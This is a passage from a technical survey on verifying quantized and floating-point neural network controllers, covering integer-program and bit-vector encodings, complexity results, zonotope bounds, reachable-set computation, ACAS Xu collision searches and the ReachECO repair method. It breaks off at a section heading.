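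More bits do not always help either. For one perturbed image, the 9-bit and 7-bit networks output a 5, while the 8-bit and floating-point networks output a 0. In another experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues computed how much a student's gender alone could change a network's predicted exam mark. The largest change grew from 15 marks at 10 bits to 21 at 6 bits, while the mean error hardly changed.

They also studied a 53-neuron controller, trained for 8 bits, that balances a pole on a cart. When they rounded the same weights more finely, to 9 or 10 bits, it still earned the top return of 1,000. At 7 bits the return fell to 68, and at 6 bits to 17.5. They then used a solver to find the largest difference between the outputs of two versions over a set of starting states. The 8-bit and 7-bit versions differed by up to 0.9. The 8-bit and 10-bit versions earned the same return, but their outputs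 differed by up to 0.1, which was also the resolution of the search. On a larger set, which covered the states visited in 20 simulated runs, every comparison with the 10-bit version timed out after 24 hours.

### Floating-point networks

A network in ordinary floating-point arithmetic also differs from its real-valued model, though by much less. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used that difference in an attack. They dimmed a natural image until a verifier could only just prove it robust, so the worst permitted perturbation left the correct label ahead by a tiny margin. Random changes of about two parts in ten million then altered the rounding errors until the network output another label. They constructed such images for five ways of computing the same network on processors and graphics cards, and each needed its own images.

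*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) emphasizes the order of operations more than the size of the rounding error. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 evaluates to 1. Parallel hardware may add in either order, so the same network can compute different functions on different machines. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or the precision and change their behaviour in response. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of these networks.

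Even the endpoint rule for increasing functions can fail. The activation function SoftSign never decreases over real numbers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, so its values at the two ends of an interval may not bound the values between them.

Integer addition gives the same result in every order, provided that no sum overflows. An integer network therefore computes the same function on any hardware that follows its rounding rules, which gives a verifier an exact function to check, even though quantization introduces jumps in the policy. Jia and Rinard mention low-precision integer or fixed-point arithmetic as a way to avoid the problems of floating-point arithmetic, as do Szász and colleagues.

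The floating-point gap matters more in practice when someone has altered the weights to exploit it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a certifier that declares an image robust if the correct label's lead over every other label exceeds L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead and ε is the size of the perturbation. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic, and its machine-checked correctness proof covers only the real-valued network. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of around a millionth or less. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Over real numbers, the two changes cancel almost completely and L stays the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors.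 The altered MNIST network kept 98.3% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard perturbation size, but 24 of those certificates were provably false.

No larger L would repair this, since the floating-point network, like any rounded function, has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the real-valued network and adds a separate bound D on how far rounding can move the outputs, valid over the whole set of perturbed inputs:

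lead > L·ε + D.

The offset of 0.24 in the grid test for the running example serves the same purpose. Murray's D is tiny for normal 32-bit networks, and the corrected test loses few certificates on all but one of the datasets.

### Encoding a rounded neuron

Each layer of an integer network computes a weighted sum of integers, shifts the sum to the right to restore the original number of fractional bits, and clamps the result to the format's range. The shift divides by a power of two and discards the remainder, and it is the only step for which a standard solver has no ready-made constraint.

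Suppose the neuron in the running example runs on a processor with four fractional bits, which stores every number as a multiple of 1/16. The weight −0.7 becomes the integer −11, because 0.7 × 16 = 11.2. For a stored input X, the processor computes −11X, which has eight fractional bits, and shifts it four places to the right:

n = ⌊−11X/16⌋.

A *mixed-integer linear program* consists of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be integers, and a solver decides whether any values satisfy them all. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, express the shift with two inequalities:

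−11X/16 − 15/16 ≤ n ≤ −11X/16,  n an integer.

Since −11X/16 is a multiple of 1/16, it is at most 15/16 above the integer it rounds down to, so exactly one integer n satisfies the inequalities. For x = 0.5, the stored input is 8 and the quotient is −5.5. The inequalities become −6.4375 ≤ n ≤ −5.5, so n = −6 and the neuron outputs −6/16 = −0.375. The real-valued neuron would output −0.35.

Clamping takes a yes-or-no variable. To force z = max(0, n), the program can use a variable b that is 0 or 1 and a constant M larger than any value that occurs:

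z ≥ 0,  z ≥ n,  z ≤ M·b,  z ≤ n + M·(1 − b).

With b = 1 these constraints give z = n, and with b = 0 they give z = 0. The upper clamp works the same way. Proving a property means adding its negation to the program and searching for a solution. A solution is an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds for every input in the region. In one of Mistry and colleagues' examples, a network with two inputs never outputs less than 2.09375 in real arithmetic. With four fractional bits it can output 2.0625, because the device stores one input's smallest value, 33.5/16, as 33/16.

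Rounding to the nearest level needs slightly different inequalities. For the quantizer in the running example they are

−3.5x − 0.5 ≤ n ≤ −3.5x + 0.5,  u = 0.2n,  n an integer.

At a threshold, two values of n are allowed, so the encoding covers every tie-breaking convention. A solution to the program would be a state with |x| ≤ 0.2215 whose next state lies outside that interval. Within the interval, n can only be −1, 0 or 1. With n = 0, |x| is at most 1/7, so the next state is at most 1.2/7 + 0.05 = 0.2214 in magnitude. With n = ±1, it is at most 0.116. The program therefore has no solution, and the interval is invariant.

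If n can be any real number, the constraints describe the two parallel lines around the quantizer, and the smallest interval they can certify is the earlier |x| ≤ 0.3. Requiring n to be an integer is alone enough to tighten the bound from 0.3 to 0.2214, but it also makes the program hard to solve.

### Bit-vector formulas

The other exact approach encodes the processor's operations directly. A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver for bit-vectors accepts formulas over fixed-width numbers, using integer hardware operations such as multiplication, addition and shifts. It translates them into logic formulas over single bits and searches for a satisfying assignment. The formula can contain the shift in the example directly, so no inequalities are needed to represent it.

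Giacobbe and colleagues used this encoding, making each intermediate variable wide enough that no sum could overflow. A product of two 8-bit numbers needs up to 16 bits, and adding 64 such products takes another 6. The solver timed out on every benchmark when they wrote each long sum as a chain, adding one term at a time, but it could solve them when they split each sum repeatedly into halves, which doesn't change the sum's value. Even so, the median robustness query took 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits, whereas a specialized tool answered most of the real-valued queries almost at once.

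Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the formulas smaller. They first computed a range for every neuron, which showed that some neurons were constant on the input region and others needed fewer bits. They also removed redundant bit-level work from the multiplications. Together, these changes made the solver up to three orders of magnitude faster.

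### Measured times

Mistry and colleagues compared their integer programs with an earlier bit-vector encoding. Most networks used four integer and four fractional bits. The times below are averages over only the queries that finished, each run on a single processor thread.

| Benchmark | Queries | Time limit | Integer program: mean time, timeouts | Bit-vectors: mean time, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
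| MNIST, two hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 1 minute | 8.4 s, 0 | none finished |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 1 hour | 450 s, 8 | none finished |
| Vehicle collision prediction | 500 | 1 hour | 2.7 s, 0 | 26 s, 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 1 hour | 89 s, 40 | 230 s, 5 |

ACAS Xu, the benchmark closest to control, is a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. On these networks, the integer programs are faster when they finish, but they time out eight times as often. Running eight threads with different solver settings halved the timeouts to 20, which suggests that a single search often gets stuck in the wrong part of the search space.

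On MNIST, the integer programs were on average 15 times faster than the improved bit-vector encoding of Henzinger and colleagues. The median times were nearly equal, at about 5 seconds each, so the advantage comes from the hard queries. The bit-vector solver failed to solve 82 of 400 queries within three minutes, while the integer programs solved them all. The integer programs also take about the same time at every bit width, because their solver represents all variables as floating-point numbers.

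Both encodings are exact, but the integer-program solver computes in floating point and accepts any number within 10⁻⁹ of an integer as an integer. Mistry and colleagues' inequalities exclude the wrong integer by a margin of about 0.000015 for 8-bit numbers, so such small errors are unlikely to matter, but the method doesn't prove that they don't. Bit-vector solvers avoid this problem because they compute with whole bits.

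Newer encodings try to reduce the number of yes-or-no variables. An 8-bit ReLU is a step function with 256 levels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, use two yes-or-no variables per neuron to determine whether it clamps, and replace the steps in between with a parallelogram. This encoding is sound but no longer exact. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, keep the encoding exact and number the steps in binary, so 256 steps need 8 variables rather than one per step. In their MNIST experiments the number of variables only halved, because they used ordinary ReLU networks, whose activation has two pieces.

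### How hard the problem is

Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers against linear constraints is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a version of the problem for quantized networks is *PSPACE-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They concluded that quantization makes verification harder, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

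Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verifying a network in a fixed number format is NP-complete, as it is over the reals. It is easy to show that the problem is in NP. An input to a quantized network has few bits, so an algorithm can guess one, run the network and check the output. (Over the reals, the algorithm guesses which neurons are active and solves a linear program for the input.) The proof of NP-hardness translates a logic puzzle into a network whose output shows whether the puzzle has a solution. The known translation for real-valued networks needs only simple weights such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which even coarse formats store exactly, so it also works for quantized networks.

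The PSPACE result holds for a different problem, in which the bit width is part of the problem statement, written in binary, and the property may refer to individual bits of the output. Twenty binary digits can specify a width of a million bits, so a single network input can be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and guessing one no longer takes polynomial time. Alsmann and colleagues also point out that Henzinger and colleagues proved only a lower bound, and supply the matching upper bound for fixed-point arithmetic and for floating-point arithmetic with a fixed-width exponent.

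They attribute the extra hardness to the richer property language and not to quantization, but their own theorems show that it requires both bit-level properties and a bit width that is part of the input. Verification is still NP-complete for bit-level properties of a network in a fixed format, and for linear properties when the bit width is part of the input.

An 8-bit controller has a fixed format, so verifying it is no harder in principle than verifying the real-valued original. Solvers were slow in the early experiments because of the state of the tools. Very small controllers can be verified without a solver, by trying every possible input. Four 8-bit inputs have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. Trying them all on a network the size of the pole-balancing controller takes about three trillion multiplications, which a desktop computer can finish within a day. Ten inputs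 would have 2⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

### Over-approximation with zonotopes

When exact solvers are too slow, bound propagation can still enclose the output. A *zonotope* is a set of the form

c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ,  each εᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ give the directions in which the set extends. Two neurons that depend on the same input share the same εᵢ, so their variations can cancel in the next layer, which plain intervals do not allow. A weighted sum maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. Each nonlinear step has to be enclosed in a strip between two parallel lines, and the width of the strip adds a new ε.

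In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot treat rounding and clamping as a single step, y = clamp(round(x), 0, C), where C is the largest integer the neuron can output. Their strip depends on where the range of x, from l to u, lies:

- If the whole range lies beyond one clamp (u ≤ −1/2 or l ≥ C + 1/2), the output is the constant 0 or C and needs no strip.
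- If no clamping occurs and the range contains no rounding threshold, the output is constant too. Otherwise the strip is x ± 1/2.
- If the range extends past one clamp or both, the strip tilts, with a slope that depends on l, u and C.

As an example, let x range from −2.5 to 3.2, with C = 15. The output is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the formula gives

0.6x − 0.3 ≤ y ≤ 0.6x + 1.5.

The upper line touches the staircase at x = −2.5 and at x = 2.5, where the output jumps to 3, and the lower line touches it at x = 0.5. The strip is 1.8 high, and Debbas and colleagues prove that no narrower strip exists. A plain zonotope that rounds first and clamps afterwards gives a height of 2.2 and needs two new ε's instead of one. A variant called the *constrained zonotope* needs more computation because it also records limits such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 for each neuron and requires solving linear programs at the end.

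They used both to bound the difference between an original network and its quantized version, by enclosing the two outputs separately and subtracting. For comparison they ran QEBVerif, an earlier tool for the same task, in its symbolic mode, which tracks the difference through the layers. They did not use its option to refine the bounds with integer programs. The table gives the average width of the bounds on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 or 10 bits, and the average time for the two slower methods. Plain zonotopes took 3 milliseconds or less. The radius is the permitted change in each input, in units of 1/256.

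| Radius | Width, QEBVerif | Width, constrained zonotope | Width, plain zonotope | Time, QEBVerif | Time, constrained zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.42 s | 0.09 s |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 0.49 s | 0.17 s |
| 13 | 74 | 112 | 175 | 0.61 s | 0.41 s |
| 19 | 194 | 327 | 512 | 0.64 s | 0.54 s |
| 26 | 435 | 706 | 1,108 | 0.66 s | 0.69 s |

Constrained zonotopes give much tighter average bounds than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii, mainly because of their results at 6 bits. At 10 bits, QEBVerif's bounds are already slightly tighter at a radius of 6. At radii of 13 and above, QEBVerif's bounds are tighter on average, and at 26 it is also faster.

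The likely reason is that the zonotope method encloses the two networks independently. At a radius of 19, its bounds vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so they mostly measure how loosely the method encloses each network and hardly measure quantization error. Sharing the input's ε's between the two networks did not help, which suggests that the separate strips for the neurons in the hidden layers are the cause. All the experiments used neighbourhoods of a single input point, so the radius at which QEBVerif becomes the better method may differ for other input regions.

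### From a difference bound to a loop guarantee

Suppose a tool has shown that the quantized policy π_q never differs from the original π by more than ε on some region. Then

π_q(y) = π(y) + d,  |d| ≤ ε,

and d acts on the plant as a disturbance on the action, which a proof for the original policy can absorb in the same way as the error of an output quantizer. If the original network computes −0.7x, the plant of the running example satisfies

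|x| ≤ 2 × (ε + 0.05).

Rounding only the output gives the earlier bound of 0.3. If rounding inside the network raises ε from 0.1 to 0.15, the bound becomes 0.4.

The difference bound has to hold on the whole invariant set, because the loop may visit any state in it. A larger ε means a larger set, on which the tool must then bound the difference again. The pole-balancing study shows how this can fail. On the starting states, the 8-bit and 10-bit controllers differ by at most 0.1, so a certificate for one of them that tolerates such a disturbance might seem to cover the other. But the pole does not stay among the starting states, and on the larger set the solver found no bound in 24 hours. (If an engineer estimates ε from samples instead, the loop guarantee also holds only with some probability.)

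Over-approximation has a similar problem, because its bounds are useful only on small boxes. Covering the full range of five inputs takes several million boxes of radius 6. At 170 milliseconds per box, the analysis would take about a week on one processor with a constrained zonotope. That is feasible for a proof that an engineer runs once, but each additional input multiplies the number of boxes by about 20.

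For policies that choose from a list of actions, a small difference in the scores can still change the choice. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report that an 8-bit version of ACAS Xu can lead an aircraft more than 13 miles away from the path that the floating-point version would choose. To prevent this, they compute the highest confidence at which the two versions can disagree on any input. At run time, the controller accepts the quantized network's choice if its confidence is above that value, and otherwise uses a more precise network. The controller's choices always match those of the floating-point network, with 3.8 times less computation on average. In a loop proof, d is then zero, and a certificate for the floating-point policy carries over unchanged. However, the computing time varies from action to action, and the device needs room for the more precise networks.

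### Training for verifiability

Quantization-aware training, in which the network rounds during training, mainly preserves performance. Giacobbe and colleagues' first network reached only 77% accuracy on MNIST when they rounded it to 6 bits after training. A convolutional network they trained for 6 bits reached 98.5%, and their solver found successful perturbations for only 3 of 198 images at the smaller perturbation size. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the training method alone. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen stress that this kind of training provides no formal guarantee.

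Certified training goes further and optimizes the bounds themselves. One example is the quantization-aware interval method, which passes intervals through every rounding step. Interval bounds are loose on an ordinary network because of the dependency problem. A network trained on its own interval bounds learns weights that rely less on terms canceling, so a test that takes little compute succeeds where it would otherwise fail. Classifiers need bounds that keep the correct label's score highest. For a controller, training could instead penalize the quantity used in the loop proof, such as the difference bound ε or the range of the residual.

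Restricting the weights may reduce performance. In *Learning Verifiable Representations*, Lechner (2022) studied adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbations, for robots that follow a person or drive a car. He concluded that its side effects outweighed the gain in robustness. Certified training imposes stricter requirements, so its effect on controller performance needs to be measured too.

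Small networks are easier to verify, whatever the training method. The networks that Kresse and Lampert selected for Humanoid and Hopper use only two or three bits per weight and have 16 neurons per hidden layer, as many as the MNIST network on which Mistry and colleagues' queries took 8 seconds on average. But each of those queries covered a small neighbourhood of a single image, while a proof about the control loop has to cover every measurement that can occur in the invariant set.

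## Computing reachable sets one action at a time

A policy that rounds its measurements outputs one constant action throughout each policy cell, so a verifier can cover a whole cell by running the network once. What remains is a plant with a constant input, and control engineers could enclose the motion of such plants long before anyone connected a neural network to one. The verifier computes the *reachable set*, which contains all states the closed loop can occupy at a given time from a given set of starting states, by repeating these steps:

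1. Split the current set along the boundaries of the policy cells.
2. Run the policy on any one state in each piece to find the piece's action.
3. Hold that action, and compute a region that contains every state the plant can reach by the next sample. Compute a second region that contains every state the plant passes through on the way.
4. If the second region touches an unsafe state, stop and report failure.
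5. Merge neighbouring pieces to keep their number down.
6. If the merged set lies inside the set from step 1, stop and report success. Otherwise, start again with the merged set.

If the computation succeeds, the last set it split is invariant at the sampling times, and the checks in step 4 cover the time in between, so the system is proved safe for all time. If the sets never settle, the verifier can still certify safety up to the last step it computed. Both regions in step 3 usually contain some states that no trajectory visits, so a failure may be a false alarm.

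Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, timed the parts of such a computation. Enclosing the plant's motion took most of the time, and splitting and merging took almost none. The total time depends heavily on the number of pieces but hardly at all on the size of the network, which runs only once per piece. With two state variables, a piece near a point where four grid cells meet spreads over all four. If every piece did so at every step, one box would become more than a million in ten steps.

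Merging boxes prevents this growth, but the merged box can include states that were in neither original. In an example by Tian and colleagues, one box covers 0.08 to 0.16 in the first variable and 0.30 to 0.40 in the second, and its neighbour covers 0.17 to 0.25 and 0.32 to 0.42. The smallest box containing both has over a quarter more area than the two combined. Their program therefore merges only boxes that nearly touch and whose sides nearly line up. On their benchmarks, this kept the number of boxes small and stable, whereas the number grew rapidly without merging.

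### The running example

In the running example, the policy outputs 0 for |x| below 1/7, −0.2 from 1/7 to 3/7, and +0.2 on the mirror image of that interval. Starting from x = 0, the computation takes five steps:

| Step | Reachable interval | Policy cells it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | ±0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | ±0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | ±0.182 | 3 |
| 4 | ±0.2214 | 3 |
| 5 | ±0.2214 | 3 |

At step 3 the interval extends past 1/7 for the first time and splits into three pieces. The middle piece receives no action and spreads to

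±(1.2/7 + 0.05) = ±0.2214.

The right-hand piece, from 1/7 to 0.182, receives the action −0.2 and lands between −0.079 and 0.068, inside the image of the middle piece. One step later, the right-hand piece extends to 0.2214, but its image reaches only 0.116. No new states appear, so the computation stops with a bound of 0.221. Treating the rounding error as a disturbance gives a bound of 0.3. The computation finds this smaller interval itself, while an integer program can confirm it once someone proposes it.

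The bound is tight, so no smaller interval around zero is invariant. Disturbances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.0108 and 0.05 take the state from 0 through 0.05, 0.11 and 0.1428 to 0.2214. The third disturbance is smaller so that the state stays just below 1/7, where the policy still applies no control.

The method depends on splitting the interval by action. If a tool kept the interval ±0.182 whole and allowed every state in it any action between −0.2 and 0.2, the next interval would be ±0.468 and the one after that ±1.01. The bounds would keep growing because the calculation would not account for the policy pushing the state towards zero.

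From a larger starting interval of ±0.9, the sets shrink to ±0.53, ±0.364, ±0.287 and ±0.2214. The first set already lies inside ±0.9, so one step is enough to prove safety. Computing the other three shows that every trajectory is within 0.2214 of the target after four steps, while the disturbance bound still allows 0.34.

Sensor error makes neighbouring cells overlap, because a state close to a threshold may produce a reading on either side of it. If readings can be off by 0.01, the policy may output 0 for x up to 1/7 + 0.01, and the bound rises to 0.233.

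### Controllers with a short list of commands

The cells of the running example are intervals with known ends. A network that picks the best-scoring command from a list also has cells, but their boundaries are not known in advance. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, handled such controllers without locating the boundaries. They pass each box of states through the network by bound propagation to find which commands might score best, then make one copy of the box for each. A box near a boundary is not split there, so its copies include states that would receive a different command.

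With five commands, one box could become 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, boxes within 20 steps. Clavière and colleagues therefore limit the number of boxes. When there are too many, the program repeatedly merges the two boxes with the closest centres among those that share a command, until the number is within the limit. The limit must be at least the number of commands, because boxes with different commands cannot be merged.

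They applied this to the ACAS Xu networks, which choose once a second between no turn and a weak or strong turn to either side. The two aircraft flew at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and counted as colliding if they came within 500 feet of each other. The intruder started on a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet. A single box around that circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft collide, so they divided the starting states into 198,764 small boxes. After 12 days, the program had proved the system safe from 90.3% of the starting states. Coverage was lowest, around 75%, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. The program reached no verdict on the remaining states, but an engineer could use the map of proved states to decide when a more conservative controller should take over.

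### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked on the same networks in the opposite direction. They placed a rounding step in front of the networks, which rounds the relative position of the two aircraft, the heading and the speeds. The networks still compute in floating point, on inputs derived from the rounded state. The search then runs as follows:

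1. Divide all collision states into small pieces along the rounding grid.
2. For a piece and a turn command that could have led to it, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. With the command fixed the plant is linear, so this is an exact calculation.
3. List the rounded states that overlap this earlier set, run the networks on each, and keep those where they really issue that command.
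4. Repeat from step 2 until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a collision. Searching backwards helps because the collision zone is small. At the coarsest setting, four 500-foot squares cover it, whereas the possible starting positions surround a region more than 20 miles across. The search also does not over-approximate, so every collision it finds can actually happen in the rounded system.

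Bak and Tran then replayed each collision with the original, unrounded networks. If the original networks avoided the collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They prove that this procedure ends with either a safety proof for some rounded system or a collision in the original one. In the worst case, it has to refine the rounding to floating-point precision, which would be impractical.

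Finding collisions in the original system took less than a minute. They occurred even with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that never changed course. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the networks turned it back in. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the angle a likely cause. It comes from how the system represents angles and would occur even without quantization.

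Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated encounters with a changing altitude difference in batches of 1.5 million, and each batch contained 0.07 collisions on average. In 100 such batches, the fastest own aircraft that collided flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

They also proved that the rounded system is safe for part of the operating range, when the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the unrounded networks, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install the rounding step. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet between checks, more than twice the width of the collision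 zone, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran note that standard methods for enlarging the sets would close this gap. The gap does not affect the collisions they found.

### Training with the cells built in

Whereas Bak and Tran added rounding to networks that others had trained without it, Tian and colleagues build it in before training. They insert an *abstraction layer* between the input and the first hidden layer, which replaces each measurement with the two ends of the interval it falls in. With intervals of width 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), as does every other state in that square. The layer's weights are fixed and come before all the trainable ones, so gradient descent never has to differentiate through the layer's jumps, and ordinary training algorithms work without a straight-through estimator. In their experiments, networks with the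 layer earned rewards comparable to those of networks without it.

The alternative is to enclose the network's output over each box of states, but the errors from doing so can build up quickly. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with Polar, an earlier verification tool that encloses both the network and the plant in polynomials with an error band. On a small two-variable system, the band around the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. A loose bound on the action enlarges the next set of states, which makes the network's output harder to bound over that set. When the action is a known constant, only the plant's motion contributes error.

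Their program, BBReach, had to show on seven control tasks with two to six state variables that the system reaches a goal region and avoids unsafe ones. With four networks per task, it succeeded in all 28 cases. Polar succeeded in 24 and Verisig 2.0, another tool, in 11, though half of the networks used ReLU, which Verisig does not support. On the task with six variables, the times on one processor core were:

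| Network | BBReach | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 15.4 s | 84 s | 113 s |
| 4 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 15.2 s | 677 s | 2,617 s |

The other tools analyzed conventional networks that Tian and colleagues had trained for the same tasks, so the table compares two ways of obtaining a verified controller, not three verifiers on one controller. It still shows that network size has little effect on BBReach's speed. A finer grid slows BBReach down, and Polar was faster on some tasks with small networks and fine grids.

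### Logic circuits that can be repaired

When verification fails, retraining the controller may help, but it changes the policy everywhere and can introduce new faults. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead change the action in individual policy cells until the proof succeeds. They call the method ReachECO, after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit.

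Reachable sets can be computed one action at a time for *differentiable weightless controllers*, which engineers train by gradient descent and then run as logic circuits. The circuit compares each measurement with a list of thresholds and produces one bit per comparison. These bits pass through two layers of small lookup tables, which store an output for each of the 64 combinations of six input bits. For each action, the circuit counts the ones in its share of the final outputs, and a last table converts the count into an action. The thresholds divide the state space into boxes, and all states in a box produce the same bits and therefore the same action, so the policy cells are known exactly.

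Changing only the last action before a crash is often too late. In their cruise-control task, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed, and it can brake at up to 100 m/s². If the gap closes at 60 m/s, stopping in time takes 60²/(2 × 100) = 18 metres. At 15 metres the cars have not touched, but no action can prevent the collision. Kresse and colleagues call the set of all such states the *losing set*. ReachECO may start without knowing it and work backwards:

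1. Compute reachable sets forwards until a box leads to an unsafe state or a state already known to be losing.
2. Try other actions in that box. An action qualifies only if every box it leads to also has a qualifying action, for as many steps as the proof requires.
3. If no action qualifies, go back one sampling step to the box from which this one came, and require one more step of safety.
4. When every failure has at least one remedy, let a constraint solver choose one action per cell that satisfies all the remedies together. The solver is needed because two remedies may call for different actions in the same cell. It prefers actions close to the original ones.
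5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Merging complicates the first step, since a merged box may fail only because of states that merging added. When a failure occurs, ReachECO therefore repeats the preceding step without merging. If the failure disappears, ReachECO stops merging at that cell and time.

The repair is a small additional circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the count. It adds zero everywhere else, so the controller's behaviour there is unchanged. Kresse and colleagues compared this method, ReachECO, with retraining a cruise controller on its failures until it passed verification. The losing set was known in both cases. Retraining changed the action on 97% of states, while ReachECO changed it on 8%.

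They prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe and that the procedure terminates. They also prove that it finds a repair that passes the verifier's checks whenever one exists, provided the search tries the necessary actions and the solver does not run out of time. This last guarantee depends on the grid, as the running example shows. Suppose |x| must not exceed 0.2. The controller must use the same action throughout the middle cell. With an action of 0, the state can reach 0.221, and with 0.2 or −0.2 it can jump from 0 to |x| = 0.25. No choice of actions on these cells is safe, so ReachECO would return "unknown". Moving the threshold from 1/7 to 0.1 would lower the bound on |x| to 0.17, but ReachECO can change only the actions.

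The table shows results on three simulated tasks. The cruise control results are averages over five controllers, which ReachECO repaired without being given the losing set.

| Task | State variables | Policy cells | Cells changed | Time | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 2 | 6,724 | 153 | 19 s | for all time |
| Docking2D, controller 1 | 4 | 689 million | 5 | 15 min | until docked |
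| Docking2D, controller 2 | 4 | 689 million | 0 | 23 min | until docked |
| Docking2D, controller 3 | 4 | 689 million | 3,309 | 65 min | until docked |
| Car2D | 4 | 40,000 | 39 | 42 s | until the goal, or for 100 steps |

Before repair, the five cruise controllers collided in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. After repair, the reachable set of each controller stopped growing, which certifies all five for an infinite horizon. The versions that ReachECO repaired with the losing set known had no collisions in simulation, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because collisions had carried a heavy penalty. The task is easy, with only two state variables and brakes about ten times as strong as a real car's.

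In Docking2D, which is harder, a spacecraft has to approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock. The computation ran for more than 850 steps before every set had reached the dock. Controller 2 needed no repair. In simulation, 4.4% of its runs from a wider circle of starting points broke the speed limit, but none from the certified starting region did, and the certificate covers only that region. The repair of controller 3 affects fewer than one cell in 200,000, but in hardware the patch takes about 6,400 lookup tables, almost as many as the controller itself, which takes about 6,900.

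In Car2D, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO made the controller certifiable by changing the steering in 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether these cells contained rare real collisions or only states that the over-approximation had added. The repair is useful either way because the new controller has a certificate and the original did not, but it does not show that simulation missed a real failure.

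### Dimension, precision and the model

The examples that verifiers have handled this way have few state variables. At the resolution of the Docking2D controllers, six variables would give 18 trillion cells. A verifier visits only the cells that the loop can reach, but their number also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Logic-circuit controllers have learned to make a simulated humanoid walk, but that task has hundreds of measurements, far too many to certify a controller cell by cell.

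Repair also adds computation. On the full cruise-control task, ReachECO had to search 11 or more steps ahead when it wasn't given the losing set. This was infeasible with 11 candidate actions per step, so Kresse and colleagues restricted it to full braking. Good backup actions are less obvious for most plants. On a smaller version of the task, the time fell from 163 seconds to 29 when ReachECO stored the losing states it found, and to 3 when it was given the losing set from the start.

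Boxes also enclose motion only coarsely. In Car2D, ReachECO bounds the car's position between samples by assuming it could move in any direction at full speed for a tenth of a second, which adds about 10 centimetres on every side. If this margin causes a failure, ReachECO tries again with intervals of a hundredth of a second. Kresse and colleagues chose these bounds for speed on graphics processors and derived them separately for each task, so a new plant requires new derivations.

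All four studies assume that the equations of motion are exactly right and that no disturbance acts on the plant. The method can account for disturbances by enlarging every piece at every step, as the running example shows. But larger pieces overlap more cells, so the computation becomes slower and less precise.

### Branch-and-bound without policy cells

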